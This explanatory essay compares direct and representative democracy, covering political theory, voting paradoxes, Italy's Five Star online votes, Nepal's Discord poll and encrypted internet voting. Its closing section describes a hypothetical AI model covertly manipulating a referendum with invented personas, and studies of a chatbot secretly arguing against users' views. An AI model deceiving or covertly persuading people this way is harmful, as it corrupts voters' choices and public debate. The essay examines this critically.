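# Online Direct Democracy and Representative Democracy: What Collective Consensus by Computer Would Require

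## Why democracies elect representatives, and how consensus differs from a majority

In a direct democracy, citizens decide laws or policies themselves, by vote or in assembly. In ancient Athens, the best-known example, male citizens met to debate and vote on laws. In a representative democracy, citizens elect people who decide for them and whom they can vote out. Nearly all democracies today are representative, though many also hold referendums, in which the whole electorate votes on a single question.

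The usual reason for electing representatives is that a nation is too big to meet in one place. Computer networks weaken that reason, because millions of people can now read one another's proposals and vote from home. Whether they could govern without representatives depends partly on whether distance was ever the main obstacle. It also depends on what counts as agreement among so many people, since counting votes and seeking consensus can pick different winners from the same opinions.

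### The arguments over representation

In *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected lawmaking by representatives. He argued that laws express the general will, meaning roughly the will of the citizens when they aim at the common good, and that nobody can will something on another person's behalf, because a will "is either the same, or other". On his view, deputies can be the people's stewards but cannot make final decisions for them, and a law that the people have not ratified in person is no law. He wrote that the English, who thought themselves free, were free only while they were electing a parliament.

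Rousseau wanted the people to make the laws, but he left carrying them out to magistrates whom the people commission and can dismiss. He wrote that in a well-run city "every man flies to the assemblies", while under a bad government people stay at home because they expect the general will to lose anyway. If he is right, people may skip an online vote because they doubt that it matters, and better software will not change that.

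Rousseau feared that representatives would enslave the people, whereas James Madison feared that a majority of the people would oppress the rest. Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) for a New York newspaper to defend the proposed Constitution of the United States. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest that sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He argued that an ordinary vote defeats a minority faction but lets a majority faction get its way. In a "pure Democracy", where a small number of citizens assemble and govern in person, he saw nothing to stop a majority from sacrificing the weaker party.

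Madison offered two remedies. The first was election, which would "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a chosen body of people with better judgement, though he admitted that the effect could be the reverse if men of "sinister designs" won votes and then betrayed the voters. He put more trust in the second, size. A large republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and one that does will find it harder to discover its own strength and act together. That difficulty depends on slow communication, and the members of a scattered majority can now find each other online in an afternoon. A large country still has the protection of varied interests, but it has lost the protection of distance.

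*The Federalist 63* (1788), a later essay in the same series, which was published under the pen name Publius, argues that the people sometimes call for measures they will soon regret, and that a senate can delay the decision until they have calmed down. Publius gave the example of Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and put up statues to them the next. He thought a large population could make such mistakes too, and that one spread over a wide territory might even believe false reports for longer. He therefore counted it a merit of the American system that it excluded "the people in their collective capacity" from any share in government. He also conceded that representatives may betray the people, which the people can never wilfully do to themselves, so he wanted two separate chambers to agree on every act.

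The English philosopher John Stuart Mill reached the same institutions from premises much closer to Rousseau's. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that the best government places final power in the whole community, because each person is the only safe guardian of his own interests and others overlook them even when they mean well. Mill thought the Parliament of his day, which working men had no part in electing, was generous to them, but he doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any merit in the workers' side of a strike. He also argued that taking part in government educates citizens. A citizen who sits on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh interests other than his own, and Mill thought that the courts and assembly of Athens had raised the average Athenian above any other mass of people in history. He then argued for representation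 on the basis of size alone. In any community larger than a small town, people can take part personally only in minor public business, so the ideal government must be representative. This argument doesn't depend on representatives being wiser than the people who elect them, so if the problem of size could be removed, Mill's premises would support direct democracy.

Some theorists hold that representatives must follow their constituents' instructions, and others that they must use their own judgement. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, quoted in *New mediation and direct representation* (Coleman, 2005), rejected that choice. For Pitkin, a representative acts independently but responsively, and owes constituents a good explanation whenever the representative and constituents disagree. If a tally of votes decides instead, there is no representative whom voters can ask for an explanation or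 vote out.

Switzerland combines representative and direct democracy. An elected parliament of two chambers writes federal law, and most of its laws never face a popular vote. But citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and they can bring their own constitutional amendment to a vote by collecting 100,000 within 18 months. Amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters backed a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted no. The Swiss record also supports Mill's point about excluded groups. In 1959 an all-male electorate refused women the federal vote by about two to one, and women did not gain it until 1971.

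### Dahl's arithmetic

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University, illustrated the problem of size in *On Democracy* (1998) by calculating how long a meeting would last if everyone spoke for ten minutes. A committee of ten would need an hour and forty minutes, and a village with a hundred adults would need about two eight-hour days. Some Greek theorists thought ten thousand citizens was a good number for a self-governing city. One round of speeches on one subject would take that many people about 208 eight-hour days, or 625 days if each spoke for half an hour.

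Dahl acknowledged that not everybody wants to speak and that people settle many things in conversation outside the meeting. He also cited the records of 1,129 town meetings held in small Vermont towns between 1970 and 1994. Attendance averaged 139 people at its highest point, about 19 per cent of eligible voters, and 45 of them spoke. The meetings lasted almost four hours, enough to give each person present two minutes and fourteen seconds. In any assembly of some size, then, a few people talk and the rest listen and vote. Dahl concluded that the talkers effectively become representatives, although nobody has chosen them and nothing ensures that they resemble the others. Residents who notice this may reasonably prefer to elect the people who speak for them.

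The same arithmetic is also a problem for elected representatives. When Dahl wrote, a member of the US House of Representatives had more than 400,000 adult constituents. Meeting each of them for ten minutes would take over twenty years, working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

Dahl thought that electronic meetings solved the wrong problem. In a lecture published as *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) granted that electronic means could in principle abolish distance, but called the limits of time "inexorable", since the time needed is the number of messages multiplied by the minutes that a meaningful message takes. This is right about speech, but ten thousand people can all type at once, so composing no longer takes 208 days. Reading is still slow. If each person writes one short proposal and a reader spends ten seconds on each, reading them all takes almost 28 hours,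 and every participant who wants to hear everyone must spend those hours. Delegated voting, opinion mapping and AI-drafted summaries all spare people most of that reading, but each gives some person or system the job of choosing what people see.

### Voting from the living room

The proposal for direct democracy is older than the internet. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that no state can have authority over people who remain autonomous, unless perhaps they make its laws themselves. He argued that electing representatives does not meet that condition, partly because of simple arithmetic. If four issues have three, four, two and three serious alternatives, they combine into 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms. A voter choosing among a handful of candidates will probably find none who shares his views on all four issues, so he has to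 compromise before he votes.

Wolff held that the obstacles to direct democracy were "merely technical", and he described a machine to remove them. Each home would have a voting device attached to the television set, with a thumbprint reader to prevent fraud and a line to a computer in Washington. Every evening all stations would carry a debate on the bills before the nation, with background briefings and question periods. An official called the Public Dissenter would make sure unusual opinions were heard. On Friday the country would vote on the measures one by one, and a simple majority would decide. Wolff said he meant the proposal "a good deal more than half in earnest".

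Wolff expected critics to object that the masses would vote for giveaways and swing between war fever and isolation. He agreed that there would be chaos at first, but thought that people would soon grow responsible and demand better news once they saw that their votes had immediate effects. He offered no evidence for this, and little was available in 1970. He conceded that listening to a debate is much more passive than taking part in one. He said less about the committees of experts who would recommend new measures and draft the bills, although whoever appoints those committees would have a large share of the power he wanted to give to the viewers.

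The British political scientist Ian Budge defended electronic direct democracy more cautiously in *The New Challenge of Direct Democracy* (1996). He argued that direct democracy could keep parties and procedures, and that critics were wrong to compare representative government with an imaginary direct democracy that has neither. Parties could still frame the options, advise voters and form governments while citizens voted on the important measures. He also argued that if citizens are competent to choose between whole programmes at a general election, it is odd to call them incompetent to judge one policy at a time. Because Budge's version keeps much of representative democracy, it is easier to defend but differs less from the existing system.

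Writers before and after Budge made larger claims, several of which Coleman collects. The futurist Alvin Toffler said that the old objections to direct democracy were weakening as those to representative democracy grew stronger. Dick Morris, a former adviser to President Clinton, predicted that the internet might transform "our very form of government". Critics answered that these writers had ignored scale, complexity and design. Coleman took neither side, and thought digital media could make representation a more direct, two-way relationship without abolishing it.

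The Italian political philosopher Norberto Bobbio had already objected on other grounds. In his 1984 essay collection, *The Future of Democracy*, he called it childish to hope that computers would bring direct democracy. Italy passed so many laws each year, he argued, that a conscientious citizen would have to vote about once a day. He thought so much participation would probably leave the public sated and then apathetic. Bobbio did not oppose referendums, and he believed a democracy could combine direct and representative institutions. His objection applies more to Wolff than to Budge, who would send only the major questions to the voters, though somebody would then have to decide which questions are major.

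### What a majority settles

All these writers took for granted that a vote would end in a majority count. Majority rule means that the option with more than half the votes wins, however the votes are spread across groups. It is one method of aggregation, the combining of many individual opinions into a single collective result, and for a choice between two options it has a remarkable justification. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that always returns a result (a win for either option or a tie) and also meets three conditions:

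- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

To prove this, suppose that 40 people vote for A, 40 vote for B and 20 abstain. By anonymity, only the totals matter. If A won, then by neutrality B would have to win if all 80 voters switched sides. But the totals would still be 40 and 40, so A would also have to win. The only consistent result is a tie. If one abstainer then votes for A, A wins 41 to 40 by positive responsiveness, and every further vote for A keeps it ahead. The same steps work with any numbers, so only majority rule can satisfy these conditions.

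With three options the guarantee disappears. Say that three neighbours must choose a use for an empty site.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | school | clinic |
| Ben | school | clinic | park |
| Cem | clinic | park | school |

Ana and Cem prefer the park to the school, so the park beats the school by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the clinic, and Ben and Cem prefer the clinic to the park. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle in which each option loses to another, a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the chair holds a vote between two of the options and puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, the clinic wins if the first vote is between the park and the school, but the park wins if the first vote is between the school and the clinic.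 Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore determines the outcome, even without voting.

A majority can also contradict itself on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the same three people sit on a town council considering a tram. They agree that the town should build it if and only if the town can afford it and it would reduce traffic.

| | Can the town afford it? | Would it reduce traffic? | Build it? |
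|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cem | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's views are consistent, but the council as a whole accepts both reasons for the tram and rejects the tram. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later called its general form the discursive dilemma. A convener, the body that sets up a consultation and controls its settings, can get a tram by having people vote on the reasons, or no tram by having them vote on the conclusion. The danger is greater when participants vote on dozens of short statements, because the statements that win majorities may together form a position that no single person holds.

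Democracies also need a reason why people who lose a vote should obey the result. Rousseau argued that citizens in an assembly vote on whether a proposal matches the general will, not on what they want, so the minority learns from the count that it was mistaken about the general will. Wolff thought the argument invalid. Even on its own terms, it needs voters who are asking about the common good and who are right more often than wrong. If they are voting their interests, the count shows only which interest has more supporters. Another common answer is that everyone promised at the outset to abide by majorities. Wolff replied that people could just as well have promised to obey a lottery, in which each voter puts a preferred law into a basket and someone draws one. He added that a permanent minority would win such a lottery occasionally, whereas it never wins under majority rule.

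### Agreement across blocs

Consensus, in the sense that matters for online deliberation, is agreement across the main groups in a population. It does not require unanimity, and it is different from a large majority. For example, 100 people might be divided into two blocs, of 60 and 40, and vote on each of two statements separately, so that anyone may support both.

| | Support in the bloc of 60 | Support in the bloc of 40 | Total | Support in the least favourable bloc |
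|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 60 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 60 | 0% |
| Statement B | 33 (55%) | 22 (55%) | 55 | 55% |

A has more supporters than B, by 60 to 55. But if we score each statement by its support in the bloc that likes it least, B leads by 55 per cent to zero. Some consultation software uses cross-group scores like this. Both results are correct because the first measures how many people support a statement, and the second measures whether it lacks support from an entire bloc.

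B still lacks the support of 45 people, compared with 40 for A, and both blocs are divided on it. The result also depends on how people are divided into blocs. Suppose the same 100 people were instead divided into two equal halves by age, with 30 of A's supporters in each. A would then have 60 per cent support in both halves. B has only 55 supporters in all, so its support in the weaker half could be no higher than 55 per cent. A would win on both tests, although nobody had changed their opinion. So any claim that a system has found consensus is only as sound as its method of identifying the groups.

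The cross-group test violates anonymity, one of May's conditions, because its result depends on who holds each view. If one supporter of A in the larger bloc traded opinions with one opponent in the smaller, total support would stay at 60, but A's score would rise from zero to 2.5 per cent.

Requiring consensus before a group acts has greater drawbacks than using such a test to compare statements. Suppose a measure passes only with more than half of each bloc. Twenty members of the smaller bloc can then stop something that the other eighty people want. If the blocs were 90 and 10, five people could stop ninety-five. The requirement also favours existing law, which stays in force when agreement fails. A bloc that profits from an unfair tax can keep it by refusing every change, without having to win an argument or propose anything better. Wolff thought unanimous direct democracy was the only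 kind that leaves everybody autonomous, but he still counted it a serious failing that it gives people of good will no way to resolve their differences.

Cross-group agreement therefore seems better suited to finding proposals than to settling disputes. A legislature can use it to identify measures that will not set one half of the country against the other. When a question divides the blocs and cannot wait, somebody still has to decide it, usually by majority vote.

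### Should everyone deliberate?

Either method counts the opinions people already hold. Many theorists want citizens to deliberate first, weighing reasons together and possibly changing their minds before they decide. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *When the People Speak* (2009) that a democracy that tries this faces a trilemma. Its goals are political equality (everyone's view has the same weight), mass participation and deliberation, but achieving any two tends to undermine the third.

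A referendum is open to everyone and counts all votes equally, but a person whose vote is one among millions has little reason to study the question. A discussion open to everyone may combine large numbers with serious argument, but participants select themselves, and people with time, education and strong opinions turn up more often. Fishkin favours a small group chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Such a group can be equal and thoughtful, but nearly everyone else does not take part.

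Not everyone accepts the trade. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore reports the philosopher Cristina Lafont's view that democratisation requires mass participation. Landemore traces the problem to the founding idea of deliberative democracy, that laws are legitimate only if they come out of public deliberation among equals that includes everyone. But she estimates that real deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people.

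The American philosopher Joshua Cohen had set out that ideal in 1989 without mentioning representatives or any limit on which citizens take part in the discussion. He described equal citizens justifying the terms on which they live together by reasoning in public. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that this asked too much. A large society could not run entirely by deliberation, and it should not try, because democratic procedure has to operate within a wider social life that it does not regulate. He proposed two tracks. In the informal track, people form opinions freely and bring problems to light through associations, the press and everyday talk. In the formal track, people in parliaments, courts, administrative agencies and similar bodies test proposals by argument and then decide. Landemore notes that even in the formal track, Habermas has deliberation aim at reasoned agreement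 and end in a majority vote. Media and parties connect the two tracks like sluices, letting some opinions and problems through and holding back the rest.

In Habermas's view, mass discussion informs the institutions that make decisions. Landemore doubts that unorganised discussion, in which some people have far more money and attention than others and some never get a hearing, can produce an agenda that reflects what the population needs. She argues that when institutions stray too far from public opinion, the correction comes late and as an outburst, and she gives the Brexit vote and France's Yellow Vest protests as examples. Her criticism is a strong argument against leaving public discussion as it is, but it does not show that a better organised discussion should make law. Someone could accept all of it and conclude instead that the public needs a better way to get its views to parliament.

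An online system can serve either view, depending on its settings. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, sort the choices a convener faces, beginning with whether the aim is a decision, a change in beliefs or a set of ideas. They point out that a group which must reach a joint decision needs more elaborate tools than a discussion thread, and cannot just stop when time runs out. Five questions matter most when judging a system that is said to represent many people.

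1. Who takes part? A million participants who selected themselves may resemble the public less than a few hundred whom a lottery picked.
2. Who sets the question? When leaders frame it and members can only answer, the vote is a plebiscite, however good the software.
3. How does the system combine opinions? It may count heads, look for support across groups or leave the summary to a person or a program, and participants should be able to check which.
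4. What authority does the result have? It may bind a government, oblige it to reply or oblige it to do nothing at all.
5. How does anyone catch an error? Voters can remove a bad parliament, and a second chamber can delay a bad law. An online vote needs some equivalent for fraud, for false information and for a majority that changes its mind a week later.

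## Online votes that chose governments: Italy's Five Star Movement and Nepal's Discord poll

Between 2018 and 2021, members of Italy's Five Star Movement voted online three times on whether their party should join a national government. In September 2025, several thousand people on a Discord server for Nepali protesters picked a candidate for prime minister, and she took office two days later. Few online votes have come closer to choosing a government. In both countries, a small group of organisers decided what people could vote on, and the voters could not check the count.

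### The Rousseau platform

The comedian Beppe Grillo and the digital strategist Gianroberto Casaleggio founded the Five Star Movement in 2009. Its slogan was "one is worth one", and it promised to let ordinary members do much of what professional politicians did in other parties. In 2018 it won nearly a third of the vote in Italy's general election, more than any other party. One of its leaders explained the victory in Noema's *A top leader of Italy's Five Star Movement*, writing that representative democracy, or "politics by proxy", was losing its meaning.

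Members voted on Rousseau, a website that opened in 2016 and was named after the philosopher. It belonged to a private association headed by Casaleggio's son Davide, not to the party. Joining was free, but applicants had to send in an identity document, and only people who had been members for at least six months could vote on the coalitions in 2019 and 2021. Members could choose candidates for parliament, propose laws, comment on bills and vote in referendums on party decisions.

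The Five Star Movement's leadership decided when to hold referendums and what to ask. Paolo Gerbaudo (2019), in *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?*, found that the leadership often announced votes without warning. Members had more freedom in the discussion area, where they could comment on a bill for 60 days, but the politician in charge of the bill did not have to use their suggestions. A plan for a guaranteed minimum income drew 4,190 comments. Most proposals drew a few hundred, with little sign that commenters were replying to one another. After the 2018 election, it emerged that the party had toned down the most radical parts of a programme whose main policies members had already approved.

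The coalition votes were the most important that Rousseau hosted. These figures come from the party, except the 2018 turnout, which is estimated from a membership of roughly 100,000.

| Date | Proposed partners | Votes cast | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The League, a right-wing party | 44,796 | about 45% | 94% |
| September 2019 | The centre-left Democratic Party | 79,634 | 68% | 79% |
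| February 2021 | A broad coalition under Mario Draghi | 74,537 | 62% | 59% |

In 2018, about one party member voted online for every 240 people who had voted for the party in the election. The members also could not install the government by themselves. Nine days after they voted, President Sergio Mattarella refused to appoint the coalition's choice of economy minister, and the parties had to propose a different cabinet. Parliament could also reject the members' choice, because the Italian constitution forbids binding instructions to parliamentarians. In 2021, about thirty Five Star parliamentarians voted against Draghi's government despite the online result, and the party moved to expel them.

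The wording of the questions helped the leaders. In 2021 members were asked whether they would support a government that created a "super-ministry" for the ecological transition and defended the party's main achievements. Grillo had delayed the vote until news came that Draghi would create the ministry. Old enemies such as Silvio Berlusconi's party were covered only by a reference to the other forces that Draghi would name. In 2019 members had voted on whether Matteo Salvini, the interior minister and leader of the League, should face trial for keeping migrants aboard a coastguard ship. Members who wanted a trial had to vote no, and Grillo joked about the confusion. Members voted by 59 per cent to 41 to protect Salvini, their coalition partner.

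These votes were plebiscites, which can also be held offline. The League consulted its own supporters on the 2018 agreement at street stalls and reported 91 per cent in favour.

### How often members defeated their leaders

Gerbaudo found that members went against the leadership in two of more than 40 Five Star referendums. In one, 63 per cent voted to repeal the crime of illegal immigration, and in the other, 50.5 per cent wanted the party to meet Matteo Renzi, who was then forming a government. Grillo and Casaleggio responded angrily to both results. Podemos, a Spanish party with a similar platform, had held nine referendums, none of which its leaders had lost. Its members could force a vote with the backing of 10 per cent of the membership or 20 per cent of local circles, but no such initiative had succeeded in more than four years.

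A local Five Star politician gave Gerbaudo the innocent explanation that members shared a strong identity and agreed on the main issues. That may be partly true, although the shrinking majorities in the coalition votes suggest the agreement had limits. But leaders who choose the question and the day can avoid votes they expect to lose, and even an honest count would then make them look more popular than they are.

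In late 2024, members voted online to abolish Grillo's post as the party's guarantor. He used his right to demand a second ballot, and 81 per cent voted against him. But by then Grillo was fighting the party's new leader, the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte, who had launched the process that led to the vote.

### The hacks and the break with the platform's owner

In August 2017 a security researcher showed that an outsider could reach Rousseau's database through the website, and another intruder soon published some of the members' data. Italy's data protection authority found that the system stored votes with members' telephone numbers, so its operators could have worked out how people had voted. In 2019 it fined the association 50,000 euros. Administrators shared passwords and could have altered results without leaving a reliable trace, so the outcome depended on their honesty. Gerbaudo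 links the attack to a fall in membership from 150,000 to 100,000, because members had to accept a new privacy policy to stay registered and many did not.

The party then lost access to the platform. The association said that the party owed it about 450,000 euros, and it stopped running the party's votes in April 2021. *Italy's failed digital democracy dream is a warning* reports that Conte could not become leader because party tradition required an online vote, which nobody could now hold. The association also had the members' contact details, without which the party might have had to rebuild its membership from scratch. In June the data protection authority ordered the association to hand them over. In August members used another platform to elect Conte, who ran unopposed and received 93 per cent of the vote.

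### Nepal's Discord poll

Nepal's Discord poll had no party or membership list behind it. On 4 September 2025 the government of Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register. Young Nepalis were already furious about corruption and had spent weeks sharing pictures of politicians' children with luxury goods. Thousands marched on parliament on 8 September, and security forces killed nineteen people. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and many other buildings. Oli resigned, and the army took charge of security. The unrest killed 77 people in total.

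The protesters had no leader, but they had a server called "Youth Against Corruption" on Discord, an American chat platform built for video-game players. Hami Nepal, a charity known for disaster relief, had opened it the night before the march. According to the Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State*, the army chief met representatives of the protesters and asked who should lead the country, and they put the question to the server's members.

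In *Leaderless and Logged In* (Chowdhury, 2025), a participant says that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening to the Discord call and that anyone who raised a digital hand could speak. The call lasted about seven hours. Volunteers checked facts in a separate room, and local television relayed the debate to people who had never heard of Discord. It was a real but chaotic attempt at deliberation. Another participant says that many people did not understand the constitution or the powers of an interim government.

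Hami Nepal's organisers steered the calls and drafted the shortlists. The final five were Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice with a reputation for taking on corruption; Harka Sampang, the mayor of Dharan; Mahabir Pun, who had brought the internet to remote villages; Sagar Dhakal, an independent politician; and Rastra Bimochan Timalsina, a lawyer with a following on YouTube. The list did not include the protesters' favourite, Balendra Shah, a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu. He had turned down the interim post and endorsed Karki, according to the German broadcaster DW.

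The poll took place on the evening of 10 September, and accounts of the result differ slightly. The Green European Journal gives Karki 3,833 of 7,713 votes and calls this more than half, but it is 49.7 per cent, 24 votes short of a majority. A screenshot in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* shows her at 50 per cent, which would fit if Discord rounded the figure. Mulmi (2025), in *From Streets to Discord*, puts the number of voters at 7,586. CryptoRank's *Nepal elects interim PM via Discord vote* reports that moderators closed the poll once Karki passed 50 per cent. If this is right, they were watching the running total when they decided to end the vote.

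She was clearly the favourite of those who voted. Several reports also called her a consensus candidate, but the server only counted votes, and nobody tested whether she had support across Nepal's regions, castes or generations. About 5 per cent of the server's members voted, which was one voter for every 2,450 people on the electoral roll the following March.

Some voters may not have been Nepali, and some may have voted more than once. Everyone used a pseudonym, a sensible precaution after the shootings, and Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, notes that the server had members in many countries. One participant remembered the invitation link passing privately from person to person. The Green European Journal describes organisers putting it on protest banners and asking 140 influencers to share it. The link may have spread both ways, but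 neither method would show who was entitled to vote. Hackers also reportedly got into several of the server's polls, according to Gupta in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost*.

### Who made Karki prime minister

The poll determined whom the server's organisers would put forward, but it had no legal force, and the talks continued after it closed. On 11 September protest representatives met President Ram Chandra Paudel and the army chief at army headquarters. Karki, Shah and two others were still under consideration, according to Rediff's *Gen Z leaders hold talks with Nepal Prez at Army HQ* (2025). The army also influenced who took part in the negotiations. The Wire's *Nepal prohibitory orders, nationwide curfew declared as army moves in after violence* cites a report that one youth group walked out after the army chief told it to speak to a businessman who wanted the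 monarchy back.

Members of Hami Nepal told Ahmed and Mukherjee, two Reuters reporters, that the group's leaders had persuaded the president and the army chief to appoint Karki. Sudan Gurung, who ran the charity, threatened new demonstrations if she did not get the job. The president appointed her on 12 September and then dissolved parliament.

The constitution gave the president no obvious power to make the appointment. A prime minister has to be a member of parliament, and former chief justices may not hold most other offices. Mulmi writes that the president relied on the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that an emergency can justify an act the law does not allow. Gupta considers the appointment unconstitutional and fears later leaders will copy it, using crowds and an online poll to get around the law. Mulmi thinks Nepal would have fallen into a deeper crisis without the appointment.

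Kiran Garimella, who studies information systems at Rutgers University, suggested to Chowdhury that a core of organisers had probably settled on a respected figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". The evidence is inconclusive. Some of Hami Nepal's members had first wanted Shah, so Karki was not simply their choice, and tens of thousands of people heard the arguments. But she would have been a strong candidate without the poll, given Shah's endorsement and the threat of more protests. Shaswot Lamichhane, an 18-year-old moderator of the server, told the Green European Journal that the poll gave people an answer when they asked why Karki was there.

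Her government's main task was to hold an election within six months, and it did so on 5 March 2026. Poudel, in *Against all odds, Sushila Karki does it*, reports 18.9 million registered voters. Turnout was 59 per cent, so about 11 million people voted, more than a thousand times as many as in the Discord poll. Shah's Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats, and he became prime minister on 27 March.

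Shah used to attack the government on Facebook, and he now announces much of its business there. The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah's Facebook page used to hold power to account* (2026) counts 58 posts on his official account since he took office, including one about mobile games the day after plainclothes police entered newsrooms and detained journalists. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Kathmandu Rally Protests Media Crackdown, Demands Press Freedom* (2026) covered a protest against the newsroom searches. The Kathmandu Post's *Panic in bureaucracy, police and judiciary amid abrupt dismissals, political pressure* (2026) describes purges in the civil service and talk of impeaching top judges. These events bear on the hope that a movement organised online will govern more openly than the politicians it replaces, but they are not evidence against online voting, because an ordinary election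 brought this government to power.

### Eligible voters, secret ballots and an honest count

A binding vote has to admit only eligible people, once each, and keep their choices secret so that nobody can punish or pay them for voting a certain way. The losers also need some way to check the count, or they have little reason to accept it.

A polling station can easily meet all these demands at once. An official checks the voter's name against a list and hands over a blank ballot paper, which the voter marks alone and puts in a box with hundreds of identical papers. Observers can watch the box from morning until the count. Online, a single message has to carry both the vote and proof of who sent it. Rousseau's operators knew who the members were and could therefore find out how they voted. On Discord, pseudonyms hid people's identities but also prevented anyone from telling who was eligible.

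Checking the count also conflicts with keeping votes secret. The simplest check would be a receipt with the voter's choice on it, but a voter could show that receipt to an employer or to someone buying votes. Even if the software is perfect, a husband can stand behind his wife while she votes at home.

Encryption solves part of the problem. Estonia and Switzerland both use ElGamal, a method that works with remainders after division by a very large prime. Election officials publish two numbers, g and h, where h = g^x, and keep x secret, usually in pieces held by different people. To encrypt a vote m, the voter's device picks a random number r and sends the pair (g^r, m × h^r). Anyone who has x can raise the first number to the power x to get h^r, then divide the second number by h^r to recover m.

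A server can disguise a vote without reading it. It picks another random number s and multiplies the pair by (g^s, h^s). The result is (g^(r+s), m × h^(r+s)), which contains the same vote but looks completely different. The server does this to every vote, shuffles them and publishes a mathematical proof that it did not add, remove or change any votes. If several independent servers do this in sequence, nobody can trace a decrypted vote back to a person unless the operators of all the servers conspire or the holders of the secret key decrypt the original messages.

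### Internet voting in Estonia and Switzerland

Estonia has offered internet voting in all its elections since 2005, and just over half of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election voted online. Voters identify themselves with a state identity card or its mobile equivalent. The software encrypts and digitally signs each vote, and officials remove the signatures before decrypting the votes. To protect people from coercion at home, Estonia lets them vote online as often as they like during the advance voting period. Only the last vote counts, and a paper ballot overrides it. For about half an hour after voting, a voter can also scan a code with a phone to see which vote the server has stored. This check is of limited use to a vote buyer, because the voter can replace that vote later.

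The American computer scientist J. Alex Halderman and colleagues observed Estonia's 2013 election and rebuilt its online voting system in a laboratory. They reported in 2014 that malicious software on voters' computers or on the servers could change votes without detection. Estonia has since replaced the voting software and added proofs of the kind described above, but auditors check those proofs, so ordinary voters have to trust the auditors.

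Switzerland, where people vote several times a year in referendums, has been much more cautious. Each online voter receives a sheet by post with a different code beside every possible answer. After voting, the voter compares the code on the screen with the one on the sheet. A virus on the computer cannot fake the right code because it has no access to the sheet. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in the published source code that would have let an insider change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof. The trials stopped, then resumed in 2023 in a few cantons with a rebuilt system. Federal rules limit online voting to 30 per cent of a canton's electorate and 10 per cent of the country's, with exceptions such as citizens living abroad. In March 2026 Basel-Stadt suspended its trial after officials could not count 2,048 online votes. The votes were encrypted to keep insiders from reading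 them early, and the storage devices holding the decryption key had failed.

Both countries use a state register of voters and let courts hear complaints, and neither lets the organisation that runs the software choose the question. Better encryption would have protected Rousseau's members from snooping administrators, but their leaders would still have written the questions. Secure online voting has not led Estonia towards direct democracy either. Estonians use the system to elect representatives, and their last national referendum was in 2003, two years before internet voting began.

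### AI-written initiatives and AI persuasion

A secure voting system guarantees only that the result reflects what people chose. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026), a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, worries about how people make those choices. He sees citizen-initiated referendums as safety valves for public discontent, but argues that AI will make them cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising signature drives and tailoring arguments to each voter. He argues that this will weaken the public debate and civic groups that make such votes legitimate.

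He illustrates this with a fictional European country in 2029. An AI model paid for by hidden backers detects anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations and collects the signatures in days. It then fills online forums with posts in flawless local dialect from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote, and every step of the official procedure works as intended.

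The argument about drafting is the weakest part. An AI that writes sound legal text also helps a tenants' group that cannot afford a lawyer. The signatures still have to come from real voters, at least where officials check them, and wealthy sponsors could already pay people to collect them. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered California's ballot process, but a company of that size could have afforded to do so without AI. Altman's point about frequency is stronger. If every group can get its proposal onto the ballot, voters face the overload that Bobbio predicted, with less time to spend on each question.

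Experiments from 2026 only partly support Altman's fears about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested something closer to the hidden campaign he fears. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among the 3,160 participants, opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

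So AI seems most persuasive when people argue with it directly, and much less so when it raises its case in other conversations. One point can still decide a close vote. Neither study tested the central part of Altman's scenario, thousands of fake neighbours who appear to agree with one another. A real campaign would also have AI on both sides, and some of the effects might cancel out.

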